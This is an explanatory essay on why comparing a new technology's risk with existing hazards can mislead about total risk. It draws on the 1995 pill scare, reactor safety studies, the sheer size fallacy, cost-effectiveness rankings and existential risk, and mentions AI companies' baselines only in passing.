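# Why comparing a new technology's risk with existing hazards can mislead about total risk

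## Relative and absolute descriptions of a new risk

People usually describe the danger of a new technology by comparing it with a danger they already know. A regulator compares a new kind of power plant with existing plants, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) compares its latest model with what anyone could already learn from a search engine. Such comparisons are good for ranking dangers but much less good for estimating the total danger people will face once the new technology arrives, since that depends on how large the old danger was and whether the new one replaces it or adds to it. Regulators, philosophers and researchers who study risk disagree about how much the old dangers should count in judging a new one. Their disagreement depends on a few terms, and people who confuse those terms can panic over a small danger or dismiss a real one.

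### The pill scare and the thousand deaths

On 19 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, carried about twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein as older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the public heard of a 100% increase, and many women stopped taking the pill. The increase was from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of the British Parliament, a health minister gave estimates from the medicines agency that support these figures: roughly 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones, or 1 and 2 in about 6,700.

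Abortions rose after the warning. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the next year. This is close to the total year-on-year rise. The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare* gives the official total for 1996 as 177,225, more than 13,500 above the year before. Since that rise could have had other causes, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, isolated the warning's effect by comparing the change in abortions around October 1995 with the change around the previous October. They attributed a rise of 6.4% to 9.5% to the warning, depending on how many months they counted, and found no comparable jump in 1993, 1996 or 1997. So the warning did raise the number of abortions, by about as much as is usually claimed. It is less clear whether the phrase "100%" was responsible.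 Gigerenzer thinks the absolute figures would not have caused such a panic, which is plausible, but Del Bono and colleagues measured the effect of the warning as a whole, not of its wording.

*Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), from the European medicines agency (EMEA), reviewed the studies and put the risk at 1.5 to 2.0 times that of the older pills. *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), from Britain's regulator, gave the same range. These estimates contradict Del Bono and colleagues' further claim that later evidence disproved the doubling. The increase that women heard about in 1995 was real, but small in absolute terms.

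The opposite mistake is easier to make with a common cause of death. Suppose a new hazard adds a thousand deaths a year in the United States. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, count 694,708 deaths from heart disease in 2025 and 3,094,593 deaths from all causes. A thousand is 0.14% of the first number and 0.03% of the second. Deaths from heart disease alone rose by more than 11,000 between 2024 and 2025, so a thousand more would be well within the ordinary yearly change for that one cause. Anyone who looks only at the comparison will conclude that the new hazard hardly matters. But if it kills people who would otherwise have lived on, a thousand more people die each year, however many people heart disease kills.

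### Hazard, risk and baseline

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a pathogen, a reactor or an AI system. A risk is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of a 1989 American report on risk communication, uses hurricanes to illustrate the difference. A place that suffers a severe hurricane once every 200 years faces the same hazard as a place that suffers an equally severe one every 20 years, but only a tenth of the risk. Many measures of risk combine the probability with the severity of the harm, but "risk" below means the probability alone unless severity is explicitly mentioned.

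EMEA estimated that the newer pills caused 10 to 20 extra clots for every 100,000 women who took them for a year. Since 1% to 2% of such clots are fatal, that means 1 to 4 extra deaths per million women. A critic who cites the clots and a defender who cites the deaths can both be accurate and still give very different impressions of the risk.

The baseline is the situation with which someone compares the new risk. The absolute increase is the new probability minus the old one, and the relative increase is that difference divided by the old probability. For the pill in 1995, the absolute increase was 15 per 100,000 a year and the relative increase was 100%. People use "per cent" for both. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a "20% reduction" can mean a fall from 10% to 8% or from 30% to 10%. Using "percentage points"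 for the absolute change removes the ambiguity, but even specialists can misread the figures. In a study that Gigerenzer cites, a third of 150 gynaecologists did not understand what a 25% reduction in risk from breast screening meant.

If a new hazard adds 15 cases a year per 100,000 people, as the newer pill did by the 1995 estimates, the relative increase depends only on how common the harm was before.

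| Old risk (per 100,000 a year) | New risk (per 100,000 a year) | Absolute increase (per 100,000 a year) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16.5 | 15 | 1,000% |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 100% |
| 150 | 165 | 15 | 10% |
| 1,500 | 1,515 | 15 | 1% |

Fifteen more people in every 100,000 come to harm in each row. A writer can also move from one row to another without changing any facts about the hazard, by defining the harm more widely or more narrowly. The thousand deaths are a tiny share of all American deaths, but they would double the toll of a cause that had killed a thousand people a year. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, also count the people who are not harmed. Out of 20,000 women, 19,994 stay free of clots on the newer pill and 19,997 on the older one. Going back to the older pill cuts the number of women with clots by 50%, or raises the number without clots by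 0.015%, and the difference is 3 women either way. The same relative increase can also describe very different absolute increases. A rise from 3 to 6 in 20,000 and a rise from 3,000 to 6,000 in 20,000 are both increases of 100%.

Choosing the baseline is a separate problem that arithmetic doesn't settle. EMEA put the yearly number of clots per 100,000 women at 5 to 10 for those not on the pill, about 20 for users of the older pills and 30 to 40 for users of the newer ones, with 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. The newer pills therefore carried 1.5 to 2 times the risk of the older pills and three to eight times the risk of taking no pill, but a lower risk than pregnancy. Which comparison matters to a woman depends on what she would do if she gave up the newer pill. The 1995 warning compared new pills with old ones, and women who responded by giving up contraception and became pregnant ended up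 with a higher risk of clots than they had on the pill. The same problem arises in AI policy, where the risk that a product adds to a chosen baseline is usually called marginal risk.

Baseline risks can also change. By 2014 the British regulator's estimates had risen to 5 to 7 clots per 10,000 women a year on the older pills and 9 to 12 on the newer ones. It attributed the increase to better diagnosis and reporting, and to more obesity. The relative risk was still 1.5 to 2.0, but the difference between the two kinds of pill had grown from 10–20 extra clots per 100,000 women to roughly 40–50. Someone who followed only the relative risk would have missed that increase.

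### Background risk and total risk

Background risk is the risk of the same harm from every hazard except the one under discussion. Total risk is the probability that the harm comes about from any hazard at all. Write *b* for the background risk and *a* for the probability that the new hazard brings about the harm, and assume that neither affects the other. People escape the harm only if they escape both, so the total risk is

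1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*.

If the background risk over a century is 10%, a new hazard of 1% raises the total to 10.9%, an absolute increase of 0.9 percentage points and a relative increase of 9%. If the background risk is 0.1%, the same hazard raises the total to about 1.1%, eleven times what it was. The absolute increase is close to one percentage point in both cases, but slightly less because the new hazard sometimes causes harm that the existing ones would have caused anyway. This overlap matters for harms that can happen only once, such as a person's death or human extinction. When both probabilities are small, one can add them.

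The assumption that the hazards do not affect each other often fails. The National Academies give the example of chlorine in drinking water, which suppresses typhoid but also produces small amounts of substances that cause cancer. Experts agree that the cancers kill fewer people than typhoid once did. Such cases call for the net change in risk, which is total risk with the technology minus total risk without it, counting the hazards that the technology reduces. If the technology in the example above also cut the background risk from 10% to 8%, the total would be about 8.9%, and people would be safer with the technology. An analyst who reported only the added 1% would describe a real danger but wrongly imply that total risk had risen.

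### One period and many

The same risk can look small or large depending on the stretch of time. Period risk is the risk in one period, such as a year or a century, and cumulative risk is the risk of at least one occurrence over many periods. If the risk in each period is *r*, the chance of getting through one period unharmed is 1 − *r*. If the risk stays the same and one period's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through *N* periods is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

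1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

A familiar example is the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Many people think the name means that such a flood comes once a century, as the Institute for Disaster Resilient Texas' *What "100-Year Floodplain" Actually Means* notes. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* calculates that a homeowner has a 26% chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century, the same calculation gives 63%.

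The relative and absolute increases in a risk both depend on the period over which it is measured. Suppose building upstream doubles the yearly risk of flooding from 1% to 2%. Over one year, that is an absolute increase of one percentage point and a relative increase of 100%. Over a 30-year mortgage, the risk rises from 26% to about 45%, an absolute increase of about 19 points and a relative increase of 75%. A builder and a homeowner could each accurately cite whichever figure suits them.

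The gap between period and cumulative risk becomes enormous over very long timespans, which matters for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A risk of 20% per century comes to 89% over ten centuries. Thorstad considers a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall below about two in a million, whereas several well-known estimates for the present century are between 15% and 20%. Reducing cumulative risk from certainty to one hundred-millionth less than certainty would therefore require cutting the risk in every century by a factor of roughly 100,000. The formula assumes a constant risk. If the danger fell after a bad century or two, the chance of survival would be the product of a different chance for each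 century, and it could be far higher.

### Four views

People who agree on all of these definitions, and on every number above, can still disagree about what to do with them. There are at least four views:

- A new risk is acceptable if it is no greater than comparable risks that people already accept.
- What matters is the total, so a new risk counts in full however large the older ones are.
- The right comparison is between the future with the technology and the future without it, including the dangers that the technology would remove.
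- High background risk lowers the value of reducing any one risk, because those who escape one catastrophe may soon meet another.

The first view is the most familiar from newspapers. The Conversation's *Don't panic about the pill* put the extra risk of the newer pills at four to six clots per 10,000 users a year, and its full title called the pill safer than driving to work. Someone concerned with total risk would reply that women who take the pill also drive to work, so they face both risks. The National Academies' remark that people choose between options, never between risks, points towards the third view, and Thorstad argues for the fourth in the case of existential risk. The next four sections set out the arguments for each view. Later sections examine the questions on which the views disagree: how people respond to risk comparisons, whether limits on single sources limit the total,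 which baseline AI companies use, and how much AI adds to existing catastrophic risks.

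## The case for judging a new risk against risks already accepted

The idea that people should accept a new risk if it is no greater than those they already live with began as a way to decide how safe a new technology must be. A government deciding whether to license nuclear reactors, for example, can't demand zero risk, since no source of power offers that, and any number its officials invent will look arbitrary. But people have lived with dangerous machines for generations. They have kept some, restricted others and made many safer, so their behaviour may already show how much risk they consider acceptable.

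### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed a way to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between benefits and harms by trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics reflect the balances people have settled on. For each activity, Starr estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person per year, then plotted one against the other. Economists call this approach "revealed preference" because it relies on what people do rather than what they say.

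Starr's plots showed three patterns, which Otway and Cohen (1975) set out in *Revealed Preferences* before testing them. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as the electricity supply. The acceptable risk seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. About 1% of Americans die each year, mostly from disease, which is roughly one chance in a million per hour. As cars became safer, more people used them, and the risk of driving levelled off slightly below the disease rate. Starr thought this was probably a true judgement by society. He reckoned that even the risk of the Vietnam War, averaged over society, was not very different from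 the average risk of disease.

This argument is more careful than telling a woman that her pill is safer than her drive to work, because it takes benefits into account. It also stops the owner of a chemical works from justifying its risks by comparing them with those skiers take for fun. Under the 1,000-to-1 rule, the neighbours are entitled to far more safety because they have no choice. The argument also draws on decisions with real consequences, which Otway and Cohen count as an advantage over laboratory studies.

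Starr's numerical rules are much weaker than the idea behind them. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to his data, acceptable voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, not the third. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Nobody can say what the benefit of a natural hazard is, and Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The other three points gave roughly a sixth power. The voluntary and involuntary lines also crossed, so the ratio between them was not fixed at 1,000 or any other number. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. They concluded that simple mathematical laws of this kind probably don't exist, though they agreed that control over a risk matters to people. Many people who cited Starr's rules left out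 the caveats he had attached.

The disease yardstick has another problem. Otway and Cohen point out that disposable income in the United States rose about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold. People may have taken to driving because they could afford it, without comparing its risk with that of disease. Accident records show how large a risk was, but not how large people believed it to be. Someone who smoked in 1940 without knowing that smoking causes cancer had not accepted the risk of cancer in any useful sense.

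The death rate from an existing hazard can also be a strange standard for judging a different kind of accident. *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*, a column written in response to Starr, gives an example. Starr counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and treated that figure as the balance society had struck between the costs and benefits of electricity. Suppose a catastrophe at a reactor caused ten fatal cancers. The reactor would meet Starr's standard if it had one such catastrophe every two and a half years. The average number of deaths would be the same, but hardly anyone would call such a reactor acceptable.

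### Reactors, meteorites and peanut butter

Starr hoped that comparisons would win the public over to nuclear power, and some officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped so too. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the commissioners, James Ramey, saw the public relations value of the work and added a section that compared nuclear risks with everyday ones. The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave average risks of death for Americans, including these:

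| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| All accidents | 1 in 1,600 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 1 in 25,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

Rasmussen's team also estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years, the same frequency they estimated for a meteorite striking a population centre. Hurricanes that deadly came every 25 years and earthquakes every 50. The team did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable, and thought a broader part of society should decide. But readers who see reactors compared with meteorites will probably still draw a conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable.

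The table's rows rest on very different evidence. Officials had counted tens of thousands of road deaths, but the figure for reactors was calculated, because commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years and no core had melted. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, in a statement to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

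The comparison also left out most of the harm. It counted only deaths soon after an accident, because nobody had comparable predictions of long-term harm from fires or dam failures. The team estimated that an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would kill fewer than ten people early on, but would also cause about 170 cancers a year for a time, in a population of ten million that normally had 17,000 a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission correctly described such increases as hard to detect against the normal rate, but large harms can be hard to detect too. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines two chemicals that each give cancer to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. If the cancer is otherwise almost unknown, doctors can identify every victim. If 10% of people get it anyway, the rise to 10.5% looks like chance. As a rule of thumb, epidemiologists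 can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more over the existing rate. For a disease that kills one person in ten, they may therefore miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100, which would mean 10,000 deaths in a city of a million people.

The most useful number in the *Reactor Safety Study* was an absolute one. The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Regulators had been used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Wellock also credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Neither result relied on comparing the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites.

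The physicist Richard Wilson used more everyday examples for the comparison in *Analyzing the Daily Risks of Life* (1979). He listed activities that each raise a person's chance of death by about one in a million: smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling six minutes by canoe, spending two days in the polluted air of New York or Boston, eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (which can contain a mould toxin that causes liver cancer), or living for 150 years within 20 miles of a nuclear power plant. A list like this gives people a feel for a probability of 0.000001, which few would otherwise have.

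A list of one-in-a-million risks leaves out how many people run each risk and how often. If each of 340 million Americans runs such a risk once, about 340 of them die. If one person runs it every day for a year, the chance of death is about 1 in 2,700. The list also mixes risks people choose with risks imposed on them, though Starr thought people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose.

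### The sheer size fallacy

None of these lists strictly implies that anyone should accept anything. The step from "smaller" to "acceptable" needs an argument, and the usual one is invalid. Curry, in *Fallacies of risk*, reprints parts of an essay in which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson names it the sheer size fallacy and sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

- X is accepted.
- Y is a smaller risk than X.
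- Therefore, Y should be accepted.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Hansson's examples are a chemical less dangerous than lightning and a technology less dangerous than falling meteorites. Nobody can choose between the chemical and lightning. As with the pill and the drive to work, people who accept the chemical still face lightning. Deciding about a pesticide requires comparing it with the alternatives, which are other pesticides or ways of doing without them.

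The National Academies' *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* gives the argument that because driving kills about 240 people per million each year, the public ought to accept some hazard that kills 10 per million. If the hazard comes on top of driving, the toll rises from 240 to 250. If it is instead the risk of a new form of transport that replaces cars completely and takes people to the same places, the toll falls from 240 to 10. In this second case the comparison is an excellent reason to accept the new risk, even though it uses the same two numbers.

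The argument works if the new option displaces the old one and provides much the same benefit, and if the count includes all the important harms of both. It also helps if the same people bear the risk, since a safer technology that moves the danger from its users to their neighbours raises a question of fairness that comparing total risk can't settle. The National Academies consider comparisons least problematic when they are of the same hazard at different times or of different options for achieving the same purpose.

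Hansson's converse sheer size fallacy is the argument that if X is not accepted and Y is a larger risk than X, then Y should not be accepted either. An opponent of nuclear power might argue that the public rejects some food additive, that reactors are more dangerous than the additive, and that the public should therefore reject reactors. But the additive may have been useless, so that people could give it up without losing anything. A larger risk can be worth taking if it brings a large enough benefit and no safer option would provide that benefit.

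Science for the People's *Comparing Apples to Oranges* criticizes a health council that contrasted motorcycle racing, which has a 1.8% yearly risk of death, with going over Niagara Falls in a barrel. Society allows the racing but bans the barrel. Using these two examples to set limits for other risks would produce very odd results. The article asks whether the council would therefore ban a chemical with a risk between 1.8% and 100%. A chemical that carried a 1.8% yearly risk of death for everyone would roughly triple the American death rate.

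The fallacy of naturalness ignores the size of a risk. People infer that a risk is acceptable because it is natural, or unacceptable because it is not. Defenders of reactors sometimes use the natural background level of radiation as a benchmark, and opponents of food additives sometimes treat "artificial" as a synonym for "dangerous". The toxin in Wilson's peanut butter comes from a mould and is natural, but it causes cancer, and food inspectors are right to look for it. Natural radiation doesn't make an added dose harmless either. The comparison can show at most that the added dose is small next to one people already receive, and to conclude from this that the added dose is acceptable is to commit the sheer size fallacy.

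### People accept options, not risks

A deeper objection concerns the first premise, that X is accepted. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and that a risk is only one part of an option. A driver accepts an option that includes a job, a house in the suburbs and a small chance of dying on the road, but would prefer one with the same job, the same house and half the danger. The fact that people drive therefore does not show that they are content with a risk of 240 deaths per million, still less that they would accept a tenth of that risk in return for nothing.

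In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) later revisited the study. The 1978 participants generally considered current risks too high. A sample of 76 people from one organisation cannot represent a country, but it is enough to show that people can live with a risk without approving of it.

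Defenders of comparison can concede much of this. Starr did consider benefits, and participants in the same survey did allow more risk for more benefit once they had adjusted the risks to levels they would find acceptable. One could say that Starr was right about the trade-off and wrong only to assume that society had already reached the right balance. Defenders can also stop arguing that the new risk should be accepted and ask only for consistency. If a regulator tolerates one risk and forbids a smaller one with similar benefits and similar victims, the regulator owes the public a reason. Without the comparison, nobody would know to ask for that reason, though there may be a good one, such as that the smaller risk is cheap to remove.

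This weaker form of the view seems partly right, but it can't be used to determine how safe is safe enough, as Starr wanted, because it is only a demand for reasons. The National Academies use the example of a homeowner whose yearly risk of dying in a fire is about a tenth of the risk from driving. That is no reason to neglect a faulty gas stove, since fixing it makes the home safer regardless of the risk from driving.

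### Setting priorities with limited money

The best modern argument for comparing unrelated risks is that they compete for the same money. Fixing a stove and fixing a car's brakes both cost money, and a government faces thousands of such repairs and cannot pay for all of them. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi complain that regulators respond to newly discovered risks case by case, so society overreacts to some dangers and virtually ignores others.

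Tengs and colleagues measured how uneven the results are. For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), they collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and worked out the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost. Others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life. The medians differed greatly from one field to another:

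| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, $2.8 million buys one year of life through toxin control or about 147 years through medicine. NCPA, an American think tank, gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. The United States spent $2.8 million a year on these controls, which saved at most one life every ten years, at a cost of at least $28 million per life. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a guide to setting priorities in health, includes an estimate that moving money to more cost-effective measures could double the years of life saved in the United States.

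The harm from toxins is uncertain, but analysts would have to have underestimated it greatly for toxin control to match medicine's cost per year of life. If toxin control saved ten times as many years of life as estimated, its median cost would still be $280,000 per year of life, about fifteen times the medical median. A more serious difficulty is that money saved on toxin control may not go to medicine. When a government relaxes an emissions rule, the savings go first to the factory's owners. Unless someone taxes the owners and spends the proceeds on medicine, the public gets more pollution without getting more medical care.

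Where the money does come from a single budget, this kind of comparison avoids Hansson's objection, because two measures that compete for the same million dollars are alternatives, however different the hazards they address. But the measures are ranked by the years of life each dollar saves, not by the size of the hazard. A small hazard with a cheap remedy therefore ranks above a huge one that nobody knows how to reduce. This means the ranking does not support the claim that people should accept a new risk because it is small, and removing that risk may even be the first priority.

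### Where a comparison starts and stops

A kilowatt-hour from a reactor does the same work as one from a coal plant and can replace it, so electricity seems an ideal case for comparing risks. For a long time, though, no single American regulator was responsible for making that comparison. Huber, in *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency handled the hazards of coal and oil power while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled those of nuclear power. Huber argues that federal safety regulation often aggravates the hazards it is supposed to avoid. An agency that regulates only reactors can block one without being responsible for the coal smoke that results.

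In *Risk of Energy Production* (1978), Herbert Inhaber, who worked for Canada's nuclear regulator, tried to compare the total risks of different energy sources. Inhaber counted deaths, injuries and illnesses along the entire chain, from mining ore and making steel to building and running the plant, and expressed them as working days lost per unit of energy. Natural gas came out safest and nuclear power second. Solar and wind power came out much worse than most people expected, because they need a lot of material and labour for the energy they deliver, and miners and builders have accidents.

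John Holdren and colleagues at Berkeley replied to Inhaber in *Risk of Renewable Energy Sources* (1979). Along with many complaints about his data and arithmetic, they objected that he had counted the risks of the coal plants that would back up solar and wind power as risks of solar and wind themselves. Much of the danger he attributed to solar and wind therefore came from coal. Reactors also need backup when they stop for refuelling and repairs, but he had not counted the risks of that backup in the same way.

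Suppose, using invented figures, that a unit of electricity causes 5 lost working days if it comes from wind, 10 if it comes from a reactor and 40 if it comes from coal. Suppose also that wind farms and reactors can each supply 70% of the electricity their customers need, and that coal supplies the rest.

| What the comparison includes | Wind | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own electricity only | 5 | 10 |
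| Coal backup for wind but not for nuclear | 15.5 | 10 |
| Coal backup for both | 15.5 | 19 |

Wind is safer in the top and bottom rows and nuclear is safer in the middle row, although the facts about the plants are the same in all three. The middle row is hard to defend because it treats the two sources differently, but the choice between the other two depends on the decision. A planner building a new grid has to include the sources needed to keep the power supply reliable, so the bottom row is the better guide. But when a planner adds a wind farm to a grid that already runs on coal, the coal plants would have burned coal anyway. Each unit of wind power lets them burn less, so for every 5 days lost to wind, 40 fewer are lost to coal.

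## The case for judging the total

Whether wind came out safer than nuclear power depended on what the comparison included. People who judge by the total would include everything, because they think a decision should be judged by all the risk that people face afterwards. On this view, if a new hazard kills a thousand people a year, all of those deaths count, however many people die of heart disease. Existing dangers still matter because they are part of the total, but they don't make the new hazard more acceptable.

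### Adding up the hazards

The formula for two independent hazards extends to any number of them. If the hazards have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>N</sub>),

or 1 − Π(1 − *p*) for short, where Π means "multiply these together". *Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses the same product for the share of civilisations that survive *N* independent threats to their existence. Each further threat multiplies that share by a number below one, so the more threats there are, the less likely a civilisation is to last.

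Simply adding the risks still works when they are small, because they hardly overlap, but it fails badly when they are large. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* gives the example of two tosses of a coin, where adding gives a 100% chance of at least one tail. The true figure is 75%. With ten hazards the gap looks like this:

| Risk from each of ten hazards | Sum | Total risk if independent |
|---|---|---|
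| 0.1% | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |

Judging the total is easier than it sounds when all the risks are small, because a new hazard then adds almost its full probability to the total, whatever the other risks are. A regulator can count it in full without knowing how large the background risk is. The regulator does need to know the total if the risks are large, if the hazards affect one another, or if someone has set a limit on the total.

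### When hazards are not independent

For any two hazards, the chance that at least one strikes is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both strike. Two risks of 10% can therefore produce different totals:

| How the two hazards are related | Chance of both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They always strike together | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 1% | 19% |
| They never coincide | 0% | 20% |

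Two dams that only an earthquake could break, both on the same fault, are close to the top row. A drought and a flood in the same valley in the same week are close to the bottom row.

Hazards that strike together give the lowest total. Whether that is good depends on whether the second disaster adds to the harm. It can't if the first has already killed everyone. But if the two dams stand above different towns, it can, and the chance of losing both towns is ten times higher in the top row than in the middle one. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) derives the conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic in this sense.

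The expected number of deaths, which is the average over all possible outcomes, doesn't depend on correlation. If each dam's failure would kill 1,000 people, and no one lives below both dams, the expected number is 200 in every row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that expected losses can be added without assuming independence, as long as nobody counts a loss twice, but that the probability of a particular catastrophe is a different quantity and needs its own definition. An analyst who reports "the total" should say which of the two it is.

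The table can also mislead because it holds each risk at 10% and changes only how often the two coincide. A new technology may make an existing hazard more likely. Suppose it carries a 1% risk of its own and also raises an existing risk from 10% to 12%. The total rises from 10% to about 12.9%, so the technology adds nearly three times its own risk. A list that gives each hazard its own percentage would show only the 1% as the technology's risk.

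### Ord's total existential risk

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this thinking to the largest catastrophes in *The Precipice* (2020). In its sixth chapter, he judges a danger's importance by how much it adds to total existential risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause. According to *Total existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, this measure works because one can usually assume that existential catastrophes differ only in probability. The permanent collapse of civilisation might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both would be incalculably worse than a future in which humanity achieves its potential. The assumption fails for a catastrophe that creates suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be much worse than extinction.

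The measure can pick up dangers that a list of hazards would miss. A war between great powers might not destroy humanity by itself, but it could make several other catastrophes more likely. Ord asks readers how much of the total risk would disappear if they knew no such war would happen this century. His answer was about a tenth. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) point out in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* that this makes war a much larger contributor than asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural risks combined.

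Ord also expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated. War is one reason to agree, since a breakdown in relations between states could raise several risks at once. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of queries from a group that reviewed the chapter, asks whether this expectation is justified and whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. There is no record of past existential catastrophes to estimate them from. The list also describes a check that doesn't require an estimate, which is to calculate the total assuming the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then never coincide, and see whether the conclusion changes.

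For ten risks of 1% each, the check gives a total of 9.6% if they are independent, 1% if they are perfectly correlated and 10% if they are mutually exclusive. Independence is therefore already close to the worst case when risks are small, and the main uncertainty is how far positive correlation lowers the total. For ten risks of 10%, the corresponding results are 65%, 10% and 100%, a range too wide to be much use. Appendix D of *The Precipice* covers the surprising effects of combining large risks. Ord says there, and the philosopher Adam Elga also notes, that these effects make very little difference when every risk is close to zero.

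### Twenty-four small steps

The strongest reason to watch the total is that decisions that each look harmless can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per century, and a panel approves any new technology that adds no more than 10% of the existing risk. The first technology adds 1 in 10,000. If the panel then includes that addition in the baseline, the second technology may add 10% of 1.1 in 1,000, and the allowance grows with every approval. If the panel keeps the original baseline, each technology may add up to 1 in 10,000.

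| Technologies approved | Total per 1,000, baseline updated each time | Total per 1,000, original baseline kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

If the baseline is updated after each technology, the total risk is multiplied by 1.1 each time. It doubles after about eight technologies and is nearly ten times its original level after 24. The 24th technology alone adds about 0.9 in 1,000, which is nine times as much as the first added and almost as much as the total risk at the start. It still passes the same test as the first, because it raises the current total by only 10%.

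A looser test lets the total risk grow much faster. Suppose the panel approves any technology whose risk is no greater than the risk people already face, which is the simplest form of the first of the four views. If every technology carries the maximum risk allowed and the hazards are independent, each approval roughly doubles the total while it is small. Ten approvals raise it from 0.1% to about 64%.

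These worst cases assume that every technology adds as much risk as the test allows, that people keep using all of them, and that none reduces an older danger. Real technologies often replace one another, as electric light replaced gas. But a panel that looks only at the latest percentage cannot tell whether it is in the worst case. Risk can build up this way even when everyone is careful and honest, because the baseline moves, as it does when a company compares each AI model with the one before.

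Keeping the original baseline slows the growth in total risk, but a ceiling would stop it. If the panel refused to let the total go above 2 in 1,000, it would approve seven technologies with the updated baseline and ten with the original one. However, the first few applicants could use up all the allowed risk on products nobody much needs, leaving none for a vaccine.

### A small chance of killing everyone

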